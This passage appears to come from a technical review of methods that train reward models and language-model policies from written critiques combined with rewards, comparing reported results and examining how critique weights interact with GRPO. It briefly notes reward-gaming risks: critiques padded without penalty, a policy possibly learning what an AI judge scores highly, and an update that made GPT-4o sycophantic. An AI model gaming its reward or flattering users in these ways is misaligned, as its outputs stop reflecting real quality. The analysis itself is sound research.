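For the 7-billion-parameter model, the paper reports an average accuracy over seven benchmarks of 0.648 with the full method, 0.616 without the process reward and 0.628 without gating. The 0.648 is a mistake, because the seven scores printed beside it average 0.634. With the corrected average, the process reward adds about 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.2, and gating adds 0.6 instead of 2.0. The process reward improves accuracy on all seven benchmarks, so its gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Gating improves accuracy on five and slightly lowers it on two.

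In one test, reward models chose the best of eight solutions to each programming problem. RM-NLHF's choices passed 86.0% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the base model without selection. The choices of a reward model trained only on outcomes passed 75.0% of the time.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps with each reward model. Both reward models can only compare pairs of answers, so the researchers used a double-elimination tournament to turn the comparisons into scores. Four AI judges then compared the two policies on Arena-Hard 2.0, a set of difficult user requests. The policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of the comparisons and lost 39.4%. Its lead was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge but under 6 with Kimi K2.5. It also wrote shorter answers, so the judges' known preference for longer ones doesn't explain the result.

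### Giving nothing for a lucky verdict

RM-NLHF still pays 1 for a correct verdict with a worthless critique. Wang and colleagues pay nothing for it. They split each human critique into separate points and have the reward model list its reasons in order of importance. The reward is the outcome reward (0 or 1) multiplied by the average precision of the list:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{\text{number of human points}} \sum_{k\,:\,\text{reason } k \text{ matches}} \frac{\text{matches among the first } k \text{ reasons}}{k}$$

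If a person made four points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the average precision is $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it is $(1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16$. This rewards the model for putting the decisive reasons first. But average precision never falls when the model adds reasons at the end, so it discourages padding less than F1 does.

The EnGRICH paper calls this method RC-GRPO. Compared with outcome-only training, it raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter reward model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. A policy trained with the larger reward model scored 69.1% on creative-writing requests, compared with 62.0% for a policy trained with the outcome-only version. On other hard requests, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

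R-Align also gives a reward of 1 only when both the verdict and the reasons are right. A checking model tests whether the critique includes the decisive reasons from a reference critique. For most pairs, Gemini 3 Pro was given the dataset's label for the better answer and wrote a justification as the reference, so R-Align trains mostly on Gemini's explanations rather than on critiques written by people. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged comments from several people into the reference.

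Lai and colleagues trained policies with the resulting reward models and averaged each policy's scores over eight benchmarks. With 14-billion-parameter reward models, R-Align's policy scored 61.7 and the outcome-only policy scored 59.4. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, they scored 59.7 and 57.6, respectively. A policy trained with the same 8-billion-parameter model, but without first training that model on outcomes or critiques, scored 58.1, so outcome-only training made the model slightly less useful as a reward model.

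The share of judgements with both a correct verdict and correct reasons also predicted how well a policy performed. On HelpSteer3, its correlation with the policies' average score was 0.95, compared with 0.37 for verdict accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, several of them trained for the same paper.

All of these methods give a model no credit for finding a valid reason that the person did not mention. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a small problem in practice, because the strongest models rarely fail their check, which suggests that good judges arrive at the same reasons. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and did the checking in that benchmark, and its own critiques failed least often, which weakens their argument. Also, by Wang and colleagues' stricter count, even the best models mention only about 40% of the points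 that people made. The missing points will include both real oversights and reasonable differences in emphasis.

### EnGRICH: critiques as checklists

The methods above reduce a human critique to a single number. *EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, turns it into a checklist that shows what a generated critique missed or got wrong. Two auxiliary models, together called MetaCritic, divide this work.

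The checklist writer reads the prompt and both answers and lists up to five specific claims that a good critique should make, such as that answer B gets a multiplication wrong. The checklist writer first learns to do this from 12,000 human critiques in HelpSteer3, which the language model Qwen3.7-Max rewrote as checklists. It then produces checklists for another 48,000 training pairs that have only a preference label. The verifier marks each claim on a checklist as matched, missing or incorrect in a generated critique.

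With $m$ claims matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique with 3 claims matched, 1 missing and 1 incorrect scores $6/9 = 0.67$. If it had omitted the claim it got wrong, it would have scored $6/8 = 0.75$, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. The total reward has the same form as RM-NLHF's, with $q$ replacing the all-or-nothing process reward and $w = 0.5$. A correct verdict with this critique receives a total reward of 1.33.

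The score ignores anything that isn't on the checklist, so critiques could be padded without penalty. However, they stayed about as long as those from the other methods.

The checklist has a second use when all eight judgements of a pair reach the wrong verdict and GRPO has nothing to compare. EnGRICH picks one of them at random and has the reward model revise it, with the checklist and the verifier's marks in the prompt. The prompt doesn't mention the right verdict or that the first one was wrong. If the revised verdict is right, the new judgement replaces the old one. With a $q$ of 0.67, its advantage is +1.17 and that of each of the other seven is −0.17. (EnGRICH subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

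The reward model then learns to produce the revised judgement without the hints. Because that judgement was produced with the help of hints, EnGRICH reduces the strength of this part of the update, initially to about 8% of normal.

Acceptance is a weak test of the revision. The original verdict was wrong and there are only two options, so switching the verdict always makes it correct, whatever the reason for the switch. The score $q$ helps somewhat, since a revision that only switches the verdict scores lower than one that also fixes the critique. But even a revision with $q = 0$ gets a positive advantage.

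The checklist writer continues to train alongside the reward model. Each checklist is used to score the same eight critiques, and the writer gets a higher reward when the scores rank critiques with correct verdicts above those with incorrect ones. Where a human critique exists, the scores should also rank critiques within each of these two groups by how well they cover the human's points.

### The methods on equal data

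The EnGRICH paper retrained the earlier methods with the same two base models and data from the same 60,000 pairs. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over seven benchmarks. The last four rows each show EnGRICH with one part removed.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
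| RC-GRPO | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| EnGRICH without revision of failed judgements | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| EnGRICH without the process reward | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| EnGRICH with a checklist writer that stops learning | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| EnGRICH with process reward and revision only where human critiques exist | 67.2 | 67.4 |

RM-NLHF scored 66.25 on the Qwen model and 67.21 on the Gemma model, compared with 65.93 and 67.44 for the outcome reward. RM-NLHF therefore showed no real gain, which conflicts with the 1.9-point gain in its own ablation. RC-GRPO did no better than the outcome reward either, but it trained on only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs because it needs a human critique for each one.

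Several things could explain the conflict. The competing method's developers ran this comparison, and they had a third as many human critiques as the original RM-NLHF experiment. They also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When all the verdicts in a group are right and half the critiques are sound, the original RM-NLHF gives the sound critiques an advantage of +1 and the others −1 for any positive $w$. Without the division, a $w$ of 0.5 gives only +0.25 and −0.25, so the human critiques have much less influence in these groups, where they are the only signal.

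The last row is relevant to RM-NLHF's "catastrophic" result. Limiting the process signal to pairs with human critiques still scored 1.3 points higher than the outcome reward on Qwen and about the same on Gemma. The tests differ because EnGRICH also revises failed judgements on those pairs, but its result suggests that mixing the two kinds of data isn't harmful in general.

EnGRICH beats the outcome reward by about 3 points on both models, but it is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the human critiques. If the checklist writer stops learning after its initial training on them, nearly all the gain disappears, and on Gemma the result is below that of the outcome reward. The continued learning matters most, and on four-fifths of the pairs its only training signal is which verdicts were right. Still, the paper reports that results improved steadily with more human critiques.

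The researchers also trained a small policy for 100 steps with each of the Gemma reward models. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, EnGRICH raised the policy's score from 84.8% to 87.1%. The other three reward models lowered it slightly, to between 83.6% and 84.1%. The IFEval result is the most convincing of the policy results because it doesn't depend on an AI judge. On creative writing, which an AI judge scored, the policy started at 15.2% and reached 21.4% with EnGRICH, 19.7% with RM-NLHF and 19.2% with the outcome-only reward model. RM-NLHF's lead over outcome-only training was only half a point here, compared with a large lead in its own policy experiment.

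## Learning from written critiques and rewards together

A reward model gives the policy only a number, even when sound reasoning supports the score. If the policy is a language model, it can also read a critique in its prompt and revise its answer. Comparing the two answers' rewards then shows whether the revision is better. But users want a good first answer, before any critique exists, so training has to teach the policy to make the same improvements without a critique.

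### Imitating good revisions

The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on its own revisions. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, called this imitation learning from language feedback and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with critiques from hired annotators:

1. A version of GPT-3 summarises a post.
2. An annotator describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
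3. The model reads the post, the summary and the critique, and writes five revisions.
4. The model estimates the probability that each revision incorporates the critique, and the highest-scoring revision is kept.
5. GPT-3 learns to produce that revision from the post alone.

After the last step, the model no longer needs a critique. Once trained on 5,000 examples, its summaries beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons, compared with 28.9% for training on human-written summaries and 22.5% for the model that wrote the first drafts.

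The critiques improved the revisions only modestly. Revisions made with a critique beat the first drafts 63.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the model was simply asked to improve its summary. The critiques did steer the changes, since revisions addressed the annotator's main point 49.6% of the time with the critique and 30.8% without it. The method for selecting among the five revisions was also fairly weak. Its choice beat a random one 56% of the time, whereas the longest revision would have done so 65% of the time.

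The fine-tuning loss does not include a reward. Scheurer and colleagues added one afterwards by training a reward model on the annotators' comparisons and using it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the fine-tuned model. These summaries matched human-written ones, with a win rate of 50.8%, though that figure comes from a separate evaluation with different comparison summaries. The benefits of critique and reward seem to add up, but here the reward is used only to choose between summaries, not to train the model that writes them.

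### Why practice at revising does little for the first answer

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the reward inside the training loop. In its setting, RL from Text Feedback, the model answers a prompt $x$ with $y_0$, receives a critique $c$, and answers the longer prompt $x' = (x, y_0, c)$ with $y_1$. The reward scores both answers against the original prompt, giving $r_0$ and $r_1$.

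The obvious approach is to run GRPO on both turns and maximise the expected sum $r_0 + r_1$. This teaches the model to use critiques. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, the model got 63.6% of its revised answers right but only 35.2% of its first answers, slightly below the 37.3% from ordinary GRPO without critiques.

This is because $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ and $\pi(\cdot \mid x')$ are different distributions, even though the same network produces both. When a revision earns a reward, GRPO makes it more likely given $x'$, but the update doesn't directly make it more likely given $x$.

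Summing the rewards can also weaken the incentive to answer correctly the first time. In most of the experiments, the exchange ends as soon as an answer is correct. Without a discount on the second reward, a correct first answer and a wrong answer followed by a correct revision both receive a total reward of 1.

The same weights produce first answers and revisions, so practice at revising can still improve first answers, though not reliably. On Binary Matrix, where the model must find each cell's distance to the nearest zero, two-turn GRPO raised first-answer accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary GRPO.

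### Training the first answer towards the revision

The first of the two methods that Song and colleagues propose is self-distillation, in which the model learns to give its revised answer to the original prompt. The quantity to improve is the expected reward of a first answer, and its gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

This average runs over first answers, but the useful samples are revisions, which come from $\pi(\cdot \mid x')$. Weighting each revision by a ratio of probabilities corrects for the difference:

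$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\left[\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x')}\,R(x,y_1)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)\right]$$

The denominator cancels the probability of drawing the revision and leaves the first formula. Judah and colleagues used the same kind of ratio to reuse data from earlier battles.

The next step is to subtract a baseline from the reward, so that answers count as good or bad relative to some standard. GRPO's habit would be to use the average reward of the revisions. That fails when critiques work well. If all the revisions in a group are correct, each one equals the average and the update is zero. With a success rate of $p$ and groups of $N$, this or its opposite (every revision wrong) happens with probability

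$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

If revisions succeed 95% of the time and groups have 8 members, all 8 revisions succeed in about two thirds of groups (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). The model would learn nothing from those groups, even though its first answers might still be poor.

Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first answers:

$$A_i = r_1^{(i)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_0^{(j)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 first answers and all 8 revisions are correct. Every revision then gets an advantage of +0.75. The signal fades only as the first answers improve, and it reaches zero when all first answers and revisions are correct.

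Another option is to subtract each answer's own first reward, $r_1^{(i)} - r_0^{(i)}$. This would ignore every case where both answers were right and usually gives a noisier estimate than the group average.

With the probability ratios in place, the first-answer baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The final method drops the ratios, however, because they are unusable for long answers. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, the probabilities of a token with and without the critique differed by about 14% on average. Over a whole answer the differences multiply, and the average logarithm of the ratio was 142, which corresponds to a factor of more than $10^{61}$. Clipping the ratios still left training unstable. The update actually used is

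$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla \log \pi\big(y_1^{(i)} \mid x\big)$$

added to the ordinary two-turn GRPO update. The proof that the baseline is neutral doesn't cover this version. The ratios would have made revisions that the model could hardly have written unaided count for almost nothing. Without them, a correct revision counts fully, and the method becomes a form of imitation that the reward controls.

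The baseline sets the strength of that imitation. When no first answers are correct, the update only copies successful revisions, much as in the 2023 method. When 25% of first answers are correct, successful revisions have a weight of 0.75 and failed ones a weight of −0.25. At 90%, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9, so the model mostly learns what to avoid. In tests on Knights and Knaves puzzles and mathematics, this baseline worked better than using the average reward of the revisions as the baseline, and both worked better than copying successful revisions alone.

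### Predicting the critique

The second method, feedback modelling, makes the critique itself something to learn. The model sees the prompt and its first answer, and learns to predict the critique word by word. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r_0 + r_1] - w\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(c \mid x, y_0)\big]$$

with $w = 0.2$. The gradient of the second term passes only through the words of the critique, so it doesn't directly change the probability of $y_0$.

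Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict critiques improves a model's answers because rewards alone are too rare. The untrained model solves about 1 in 1,000 Binary Matrix puzzles, so it would need on the order of 1,000 attempts to estimate even one component of the gradient reliably. A critique gives it many words to learn from after every failure, and so can shape parts of the network's internal representation that rewards rarely affect. Their proof makes this effect plausible but does not guarantee it for a real model, because it covers an idealised case with a simple policy and a fixed set of answers, and assumes that the critiques are informative in the right directions.

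A model that can predict critiques can also criticise its own answers after training. In tests with up to five rounds of self-criticism, accuracy rose for the first few rounds and then levelled off.

### Large gains on puzzles, small ones in mathematics

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, rather than a person, wrote the critiques. Each critique was up to 200 words long and ended by stating whether the attempt was correct. The table shows the percentage of first answers that were correct, with no critiques given at test time.

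| Test | Before training | GRPO | Two-turn GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, DAPO training set | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, DeepMath training set | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
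| AIME 2024, DAPO training set | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024, DeepMath training set | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Both methods more than doubled the accuracy of reward-only training on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path. On Shortest Path, the model trained with ordinary GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" regardless of the grid, and critiques helped it stop by pointing to moves it had overlooked.

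In mathematics, the gains over ordinary GRPO were 2 to 8 percentage points on MATH500 and at most 3 points on AIME, or one problem out of 30. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques help most when the training and test problems are similar, as they are for generated puzzles.

Self-distillation scored 8.80 on story writing, compared with 6.83 for GRPO, when a language model graded the stories from 1 to 10. A method that rewrites only the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged reached 8.25, so much of the gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly.

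It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the criticism and how much from the stronger model's knowledge. In one example from Shortest Path, the critique lists every square on the way to the destination. In another, from mathematics, it corrects the last sum, which gives away the final answer. The paper doesn't compare against training the small model directly on the large model's own solutions, which would have helped separate the two effects. Critiques that stated only whether the attempt was correct did less well with self-distillation.

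### Four other designs

Several related methods use the critique in different ways. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds revisions to the group of answers that GRPO compares. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents GOLF, which bases each revision on a whole group of failures. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a critique only when every answer fails, and allows up to two rounds of revision. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) skips the revision and has the model reconsider its original answer token by token.

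| Method | What the critique does | What the policy learns from it | Reward in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-GRPO | prompts a revision of each answer when all fail | selected revisions, as answers to the original prompt | yes |
| GOLF | joins the failed answers in one prompt for new attempts | one successful revision per failed group, plus practice at revising | yes |
| MulFeRL | prompts a new group of answers when all fail | the contrast between success and failure | yes, and without a contrast there is no update |
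| Self-distillation policy optimization | changes the probabilities of the tokens already written | the changed probabilities | no, unless mixed with GRPO |

The self-distillation in the last row shares little but its name with Song and colleagues' method, which learns from a new answer and still uses the reward.

### Rescuing groups in which every answer fails

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of eight wrong answers. GOLF replaces one of them at random with a successful revision. The average reward becomes 0.125, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.875 and each remaining answer gets −0.125. Neither GOLF nor Critique-GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation. Critique-GRPO adds revisions to the group instead of replacing answers, and selects correct ones when available.

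The model would rarely have produced these revisions unaided, so both methods change how much each token counts. Critique-GRPO replaces the usual probability ratio with $p/(p+\gamma)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability without the critique. The update for that token is proportional to $p\gamma/(p+\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, a token with probability 0.1 gets nearly three times the update of one with probability 0.9. Training therefore gives more weight to the unfamiliar step that made the revision succeed than to its familiar words.

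GPT-4o wrote the critiques in the main Critique-GRPO experiments. After ordinary GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed about 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. It solved 55% of these when given step-by-step critiques, compared with 7% when told only that its answer was wrong.

Averaged over eight reasoning benchmarks, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B from 41.2% with GRPO to 47.1%. In an ablation that made one change at a time, removing the drift penalty added 1.5 points, adding a random revision gave 0.6 more, choosing correct revisions gave 0.7, and the new token weights gave 3.1. The last step still depends on the critiques, since without revisions there would be nothing to reweight. But having good revisions in the group helped little until the new weights made the model learn more strongly from them. The 3.1-point gain is also less reliable than it looks, because 2.2 points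 of it come from seven more problems solved on one 40-problem contest.

Fine-tuning on correct revisions alone, which is close to the 2023 recipe, reached 35.2%. On these tasks, imitation without reinforcement learning did worse than reinforcement learning from rewards alone. A stronger critic was not essential. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% when it learned from its own critiques and 68.3% when it learned from GPT-4o's, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. This makes it less likely that such methods merely copy a bigger model.

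GOLF shows the model all the failed answers to a prompt, with their critiques, before it revises, so it can combine a good opening from one attempt with a sound step from another. The model also practises revising as a separate task with its own reward, which should improve later revisions.

For open-ended chat, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supplied both the critiques and the rewards. Removing the critiques lowered the average score by 18.9%, and removing the other failed attempts lowered it by 12.2%. In mathematics, removing the critiques lowered the score by 4.9%, and removing the other failed attempts lowered it by 6.6%. The mathematics critiques consisted only of a statement that the answer was wrong and the correct answer, so the other attempts probably provided more useful information.

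Huang and colleagues report an average chat score of 50.2 for Llama-3.1-8B with GOLF and 40.9 with Critique-GRPO. This 9.3-point lead is probably too large. GOLF's average includes a length-controlled win rate of 69.7% on the benchmark AlpacaEval, but elsewhere the paper reports a gain of 12.7% over a baseline of 43.2%, which would make the win rate about 49%. On the other five measures, GOLF leads by an average of 5.9 points. With Qwen3-8B, it leads Critique-GRPO by an average of 2.3 points across all six. Adding revisions to every group worked much worse than adding them only to failed groups.

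### When a critique fixes everything

A very good critique creates a new problem for GRPO. If eight answers fail and all eight answers written after the critique succeed, neither group contains a contrast. This is the same collapse that led Song and colleagues to their first-answer baseline. MulFeRL solves it by pairing each success $y^+$ with a failure $y^-$ from the previous round:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\tau\big[s(y^+ \mid x, c) - s(y^- \mid x) - m\big]\Big)$$

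Here $s$ is the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under a reference model, averaged per token, $\tau$ sets the scale, and $m$ is an optional margin. The loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models. It makes the success more likely and the failure less likely. If only some of the new answers succeed, MulFeRL applies GRPO to that group instead. If every round fails, it makes no update, so critiques that don't lead to a successful answer have no influence, however persuasive they are.

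MulFeRL trains the model on successful answers with the critique still in the context, not as answers to the original prompt, yet the model's first answers improved. This seems at odds with the argument against two-turn training. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 70.8% with plain GRPO to 76.1% when the model trained on regenerated groups without the pairwise loss, and to 78.7% with it.

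The skill must carry over through shared weights, as on Binary Matrix. The format may also help. MulFeRL places the critique in a fixed slot inside the model's reasoning and leaves that slot empty at test time, which keeps training and testing similar. Placing the critique in the prompt instead lowered the score by about a point. Both results fit the view that training with critiques in the context can improve first answers, but not reliably.

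### Reconsidering the original answer

In self-distillation policy optimization, the model writes an answer, receives feedback $f$, and computes how probable each token of that answer would have been had it known the feedback. For a possible next token $\hat y_t$, the advantage is

$$A_t(\hat y_t) = \log \frac{\pi(\hat y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If a token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1 once the feedback is in the prompt, its advantage is −1.79. If an alternative rises from 0.3 to 0.8, its advantage is +0.98. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get zero.

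In one example, the model had to write a function returning the numbers up to $n$, and its code included $n$ itself. The feedback was "Don't include n." The advantages were close to zero for most of the code and negative around the mistake, whereas GRPO would have given every token the same advantage. The method also doesn't need to generate a revision, so it adds little computation.

The same network acts as student and teacher, which can make training unstable. Hübotter and colleagues therefore use a teacher that changes more slowly than the student. On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, this raised the best accuracy from 36.1% to about 50%. In the main comparison, the method reached 48.8% and GRPO reached 41.2%.

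The loss contains no reward, but the reward still affects training, because if another answer in the group passed the tests, it is added to the teacher's input as an example solution. Accuracy after 60 steps was 39.9% with only error messages and failed tests as feedback, 42.6% with only the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. None of this feedback is a critique from a person or a judge.

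Adding the reward back to self-distillation helped only when the teacher was weak. Hübotter and colleagues mixed the two advantages, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's and 0.1 on their own. The mixture did clearly better than self-distillation alone for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but slightly worse for one with 8 billion. A small model is often wrong about what the feedback implies for its answer, and the reward corrects for that.

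### The methods side by side

Li and colleagues trained several of these methods on the same 4,000 mathematics problems. GPT-4o wrote the critiques for every method that uses them. The table gives average first-answer accuracy over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| GRPO, no critiques | 39.6 | 61.2 |
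| Self-distillation policy optimization | 38.8 | 61.5 |
| Feedback modelling | 39.1 | 62.8 |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.8 | 63.7 |
| MulFeRL | 46.3 | 68.4 |

This comparison comes from the MulFeRL paper, so MulFeRL's lead needs independent confirmation, but the results for the other methods are still informative. Feedback modelling had more than doubled accuracy on Knights and Knaves, but here it was slightly worse than plain GRPO on one model and 1.5 points better on the other. Self-distillation policy optimization had done well on code but made almost no difference here.

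Critique-GRPO still gained about 3 points, roughly half the gain its own paper reports for Qwen2.5-7B. In GOLF's experiments on contest mathematics with Qwen3-8B, it scored within half a point of GRPO, but there it received only the correct answer instead of a full critique. The only method that still performed well in a rival group's tests was self-distillation policy optimization on code, where Huang and colleagues measured 47.5% for it, 47.7% for GOLF and 44.1% for GRPO.

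The benefit of critiques thus depends heavily on the task. Critiques help most where failures are common and a short hint can fix them, as in the puzzles, and less in mathematics, where these models already learn a good deal from ordinary rewards.

### Hardly any comments from people

In their main experiments, the five approaches from 2025 and 2026 all learned from critiques or feedback that came from models, fixed rules or programs rather than real users. GOLF's chat training began with prompts that people had typed, but a model wrote the critiques. Li and colleagues allow for a human critic in their definition of the method but use GPT-4o as a "feedback simulator". Of the studies compared here, only the one from 2023 trained on critiques written by people, who were paid annotators instructed to name one important fault.

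Ordinary users don't follow such instructions. Song and colleagues expect real comments to be noisy or subjective and to need filtering. Huang and colleagues want to use feedback such as user comments, and they cite a 2025 study of real conversations that describes such feedback in its title as "noisy as a learning signal".

The 2023 experiments suggest that the results of fine-tuning may depend on who writes the critiques. In an earlier study, the researchers wrote the critiques themselves, often spelling out what the revision should include, and a model fine-tuned with 100 of them beat FeedME, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. In the 2023 experiments, a model fine-tuned with 100 critiques from hired annotators did worse than FeedME, which had also generated the first drafts. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the annotators' more varied comments explain much of the difference. In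 MulFeRL, GPT-4o is prompted to state the problem briefly and then give steps to fix it, so its critiques resemble the researchers' more than the annotators'.

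## How the weight between critique and reward is set

Nearly every method that trains on both critique and reward has a number that sets their relative influence, whether an interpolation weight $\lambda$, an additive weight $w$ or a probability of following the approval model. Papers often state this number in a single line, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the scales of the two terms, because the same value can make critiques decisive in one system and irrelevant in another.

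### Why λ = 0.5 is rarely an even split

In the battle game, Judah and colleagues scored policies in hit points. Average scores ranged from −230.9 for an agent with no practice and no critiques to 161.2 for the best trained agent, a range of 392. The critique loss is a sum of logarithms, and a policy that favours neither the good nor the bad actions has a loss of about 0.7 per labelled state. The four users whose data the researchers reused in simulations each gave between 33 and 115 labels. If every label belongs to a different state, that policy's loss is about 23 for the user with the fewest labels and 80 for the user with the most.

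At λ = 0.5, the reward term can therefore vary by 196, while the critique term changes by only 11 to 40 as the policy moves from indifference to full agreement with the user. The two terms would have the same range at a λ of about 0.06 for the first user and 0.17 for the second. These values are a rough guide, because training depends on gradients rather than ranges, and the loss rises without limit when a policy strongly prefers a bad action.

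$L$ is a sum, so every new mark adds to it, while $U$ is a weighted average that stays in the same range however many battles the agent fights. With a fixed λ, adding critiques therefore increases their influence, but more practice doesn't increase the influence of the reward.

The right value of λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward in the game by 100 would leave the best policy unchanged, but λ would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.99 to keep the same trade-off with the critiques.

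In the feedback-modelling method of Song and colleagues, the loss for predicting the critique has a weight of 0.2. Their formula sums this loss over the critique's tokens. If a critique has 250 tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 0.5, the loss is 173 and the weighted term is 35, while the two rewards it is balanced against add up to at most 2. Many implementations average the loss over tokens instead, which would make the weighted term 0.14. To compare the critique term with the rewards, a reader needs to know whether the loss is summed or averaged, as well as the weight.

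The effect of a weight on human approval also depends on whether the method accumulates approval over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) used a weight of 10 for reward shaping and 100 for action biasing, but the shaping weight can easily have the larger effect. With reward shaping, the agent learns the sum of two values, one for future reward and one for future approval. Action biasing is the special case in which the discount factor for approval is zero, so only approval of the present action counts. If an episode has 100 steps left and the model predicts an approval of 1 at each, shaping with a weight of 10 and no discounting adds 1,000 to the value of the current action, while biasing with a weight of 100 adds 100.

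### What GRPO does to a weight

As described earlier, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight in groups where every verdict is right. A weight of 0.001 has the same effect there as a weight of 1, apart from the tiny constant that implementations usually add to avoid dividing by zero. Annealing therefore leaves the critiques' influence in these groups unchanged until $w$ is practically zero, when it vanishes. These groups also become more common as the model improves, so critiques can determine more of the updates late in training.

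*EnGRICH* leaves out the division, so halving the weight halves the critiques' influence in these groups. A designer who wants a common scale and a weight that can be gradually reduced could normalise each signal separately, then multiply the critique's advantage by $w$.

The weight can also turn encouragement into discouragement. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a right verdict earns 1, plus $w$ if the critique is sound. A right verdict with a flawed critique falls below the group's average whenever

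$$w \times (\text{number of sound critiques}) > (\text{number of wrong verdicts})$$

Suppose that, in a group of eight judgements, five have right verdicts and sound critiques, one has a right verdict but a flawed critique, and two have wrong verdicts. At any critique weight $w$ above 0.4, the judgement with the flawed critique scores below the group average, so the model learns to avoid it even though its verdict was right. That may be what the designer wants, but the threshold depends on how good the model already is, so the effect of a constant $w$ changes during training.

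Adding a signal also weakens existing signals. If reward and critique vary independently and by equal amounts, adding the critique with $w = 1$ raises the standard deviation by a factor of 1.41. Dividing by this larger standard deviation shrinks the reward's contribution to each advantage by 29%. OpenAI described this kind of dilution when it explained why an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic.

### An illustration: the best weight falls with experience

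A small calculation, which doesn't come from any of the papers, illustrates how the weight should depend on the quality of the two signals.

Suppose the agent wants to know how good an action is, and has two independent estimates on the same scale. The estimate from reward is right on average but noisy, with variance $V$. The estimate from critiques has variance $v$ and is also off by a constant bias $b$, perhaps because the trainer dislikes a risky move that in fact pays off. The agent gives the critique a share $k$ and the reward a share $1-k$. The expected squared error is

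$$(1-k)^2 V + k^2 (v + b^2)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives the best share:

$$k^{*} = \frac{V}{V + v + b^2}, \qquad w^{*} = \frac{k^*}{1-k^*} = \frac{V}{v+b^2}$$

The table uses $v = 1$ and $b = 2$.

| Variance of the reward estimate | Best share for the critique | Error at the best share | Error with reward alone | Error if the share stays at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
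| 10 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.1 | 2.23 |

Early on, using the critique cuts the error to a third of what the reward alone would give. Experience averages out the noise in the reward but doesn't reduce the trainer's bias. If the agent still gives the critique two thirds of the influence when the reward's variance has fallen to 0.1, its error is 22 times as large as it would be if it ignored the critique. Collecting more critiques doesn't change this much, because it reduces the critique's variance $v$ but not the bias $b$.

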